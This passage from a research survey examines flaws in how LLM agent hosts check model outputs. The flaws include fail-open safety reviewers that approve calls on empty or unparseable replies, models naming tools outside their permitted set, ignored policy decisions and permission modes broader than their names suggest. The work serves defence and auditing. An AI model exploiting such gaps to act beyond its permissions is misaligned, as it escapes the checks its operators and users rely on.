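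This can happen without an attacker. JARVIS uses a language model to pick other AI models from a catalogue and assign work to them. When Weng and colleagues tested it with an empty list of candidates, the language model named one anyway in all five runs. The names happened to exist in the full catalogue, so the program accepted them. A model can therefore still call a tool that has been removed from its list, unless the host refuses the call.

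### Checks that allow what they can't judge

A check is *fail-open* if the program allows an action when the check crashes or returns something unreadable, and *fail-closed* if the program refuses it. Weng and colleagues found 146 gaps in 30 agents where a program responds to an invalid reply by using a default value or treating the failure as a normal result.

Gemini CLI has an optional safety feature that asks a model, before a tool runs, whether the call complies with a security policy. The model should answer that the host may allow the call, must deny it, or must ask the user. The code that handles the answer has six return paths, and five of them allow the call, including when the model's reply is empty, when the reply doesn't parse, and when the request to the model fails. The only path that can deny a call requires a reply that parses.

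Two later guards would have refused the call if the safety check had thrown an exception, but the feature turns every failure into an ordinary approval before it can reach them. The feature has much the same flaw as the Java handler that logged a failed refund and then told the customer that the shop had paid her.

STORM, which writes encyclopaedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." with a reason. If the code throws an exception, STORM rejects the topic. But if the model returns any text that doesn't start with "No", including "no" in lower case or a refusal to answer, STORM approves it. Requiring a boolean, and throwing an exception for anything else, would have prevented these mistaken approvals.

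Skyvern's policy engine correctly denied an unsafe click, but the code that dispatches actions never reads the engine's decision, and the click went ahead in four of five test runs. A returned decision, like an error code, is easier for a caller to ignore than an exception.

Configuration can also fail open. Gemini CLI's documentation warns that an underscore in a tool server's name can make the program misread which server a rule applies to, so that security policies "fail silently". A lower-priority rule might then apply instead of an administrator's rule denying that server's tools.

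### From gaps to working attacks

Most of the gaps don't expose an agent to attack. For each of the 1,697 gaps, Weng and colleagues checked by hand whether a bad reply could reach code that would act on it. They set aside 83%, mostly because the gap arises before the model replies, another check catches the bad value, or the worst result is a crash or poor output. For 114 of the remaining 290, the missing condition would have stopped or at least narrowed the attack.

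| Kind of gap | Gaps | Agents affected | Gaps where the missing condition would stop or narrow an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a choice outside the permitted set | 138 | 28 | 23 |
| Checking only on the main path | 101 | 28 | 23 |
| Accepting content without checking it | 253 | 34 | 20 |
| Giving the model more authority than it needs | 90 | 27 | 10 |
| Failing open | 146 | 30 | 1 |

Fail-open checks were common but almost never decisive. The study's rules would normally exclude the flaw in Gemini CLI's optional feature, because users have to switch the feature on. Missing checks on proposed actions matter more, and these checks are among the easiest to add, since the host already knows which tools it offered. A check that covers only the main path can be as harmful as a missing one. For example, the coding agent SWE-agent enforces its limit of one action per reply only when the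 model uses one particular output format.

The 114 gaps corresponded to 60 distinct flaws. Weng and colleagues triggered 38 of them, 36 with a real model and two that needed no model call. They couldn't trigger 15 of the other 22 because the model refused to produce the harmful reply or a safety filter blocked it. This protection is weak because a developer who switches to another model may lose it without changing any code.

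Weng and colleagues then wrote a patch of 1 to 366 lines for each of the 38 flaws to enforce the missing condition. Every patch stopped the original attack, and 35 also stopped a variation on it. The researchers consider 23 of the flaws completely closed.

The other 15 remain partly open, some because their conditions require a judgement about meaning that no fixed pattern can make. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, runs generated code in a sandbox inside its own process, without a hard boundary around it. Other agents need new infrastructure that a patch can't supply. In three cases, the remaining attack fell outside the condition, or the developers had deliberately accepted the risk.

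The researchers also tried three fixes that only label untrusted text in the prompt. One removed the problem, one changed nothing, and the third had nothing to fix because the attack never worked on that model, even without the label.

### How reliable the numbers are

The 63% and 5.3% figures depend on the expected contracts, which a model wrote. Two of the researchers checked every expected condition without seeing the code, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed closely, scoring 0.95 on a measure designed for lopsided data, where nearly every answer is "correct". They scored 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, which is more common but tends to be low for such data. Their agreement suggests that the conditions are reasonable, but they were reviewing a model's list rather than writing their own. Another team might have asked for fewer conditions and found fewer gaps.

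Some evidence suggests that the blind procedure worked. If the descriptions had leaked the programs' own checks, the expected contracts would have resembled the code, but 15% of the expected conditions have no counterpart in it. The 38 triggered flaws are firmer evidence because they don't depend on anyone's view of what a contract should contain.

The runtime tests used only one model, deepseek-v4-flash, and at most ten wordings per attack, so they show that a flaw can occur but not how often it would with the model an agent normally uses.

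The sample also leaves out closed-source agents. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, but could only test them from the outside, so their results don't show whether the underlying code has fewer gaps. They found that these products tend either to ask the user for approval very often or to rely on an AI reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser.

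### Frameworks and written rules

Weng and colleagues excluded frameworks, the toolkits that many developers use to build agents. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let developers limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a call is allowed to use its argument values. A refund to the wrong account with correctly typed arguments would therefore go through unless the developer or the payment service prevents it. The audit is small, and its only author also proposes a product-like remedy, but the defaults are public and easy to verify.

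In written instructions, by contrast, developers state many rules that built-in controls can't fully enforce. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only 4.4% of the security rules in these files matched a built-in control that could enforce the whole rule, or about 16% on a looser standard. A developer can enforce "do not run `rails credentials`" with a setting that blocks the command, but no setting enforces "never commit secrets", because the built-in controls match commands and paths and don't read file contents. Yan didn't measure whether teams enforce such rules with their own scripts, and the search method missed about a third of the rules.

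### Permission modes that change less than their names suggest

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same question but starts from outcomes. It lists 599 things an agent might do, such as deleting a file outside its workspace, and works out which of them each permission mode makes possible and whose participation each one requires. All three agents it studies also appear in Weng and colleagues' sample.

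| Agent and mode | Possible results, of 599 | Results the assistant can bring about alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 |

OpenCode's Plan mode removes the main agent's ordinary file-editing tool but keeps its shell, so the agent can still produce every result it could before. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes the shell, which makes most of those results impossible. A reviewer who compared only the lists of permitted tools might think the two modes were nearly equivalent.

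The counts show what the rules permit, not what a model is likely to do, and they depend on which 599 results the researchers chose. They also assume that each reviewer works as intended. Chen and colleagues credit Gemini CLI's optional AI reviewer with adding almost one necessary participant per result. This appears to be the same feature that Weng and colleagues found approves calls on five of its six paths. If so, an empty reply from the reviewer counts as approval.

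Removing a tool from the model's list also doesn't change the permissions of the programs behind the remaining tools. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines tool servers that run on the user's own computer. When a user approves a call to such a server, the server's process typically keeps access to all of the user's files, whatever the tool's declaration covers. The researchers confirmed 150 cases in which an attack could use this access to make a tool go beyond its purpose, usually by returning the contents of a file it had no reason to read. In each case, running the server in a sandbox limited to the folders it needed stopped the attack and left its legitimate function working. The researchers counted only cases that passed this test, so the result doesn't give a success rate for sandboxes.
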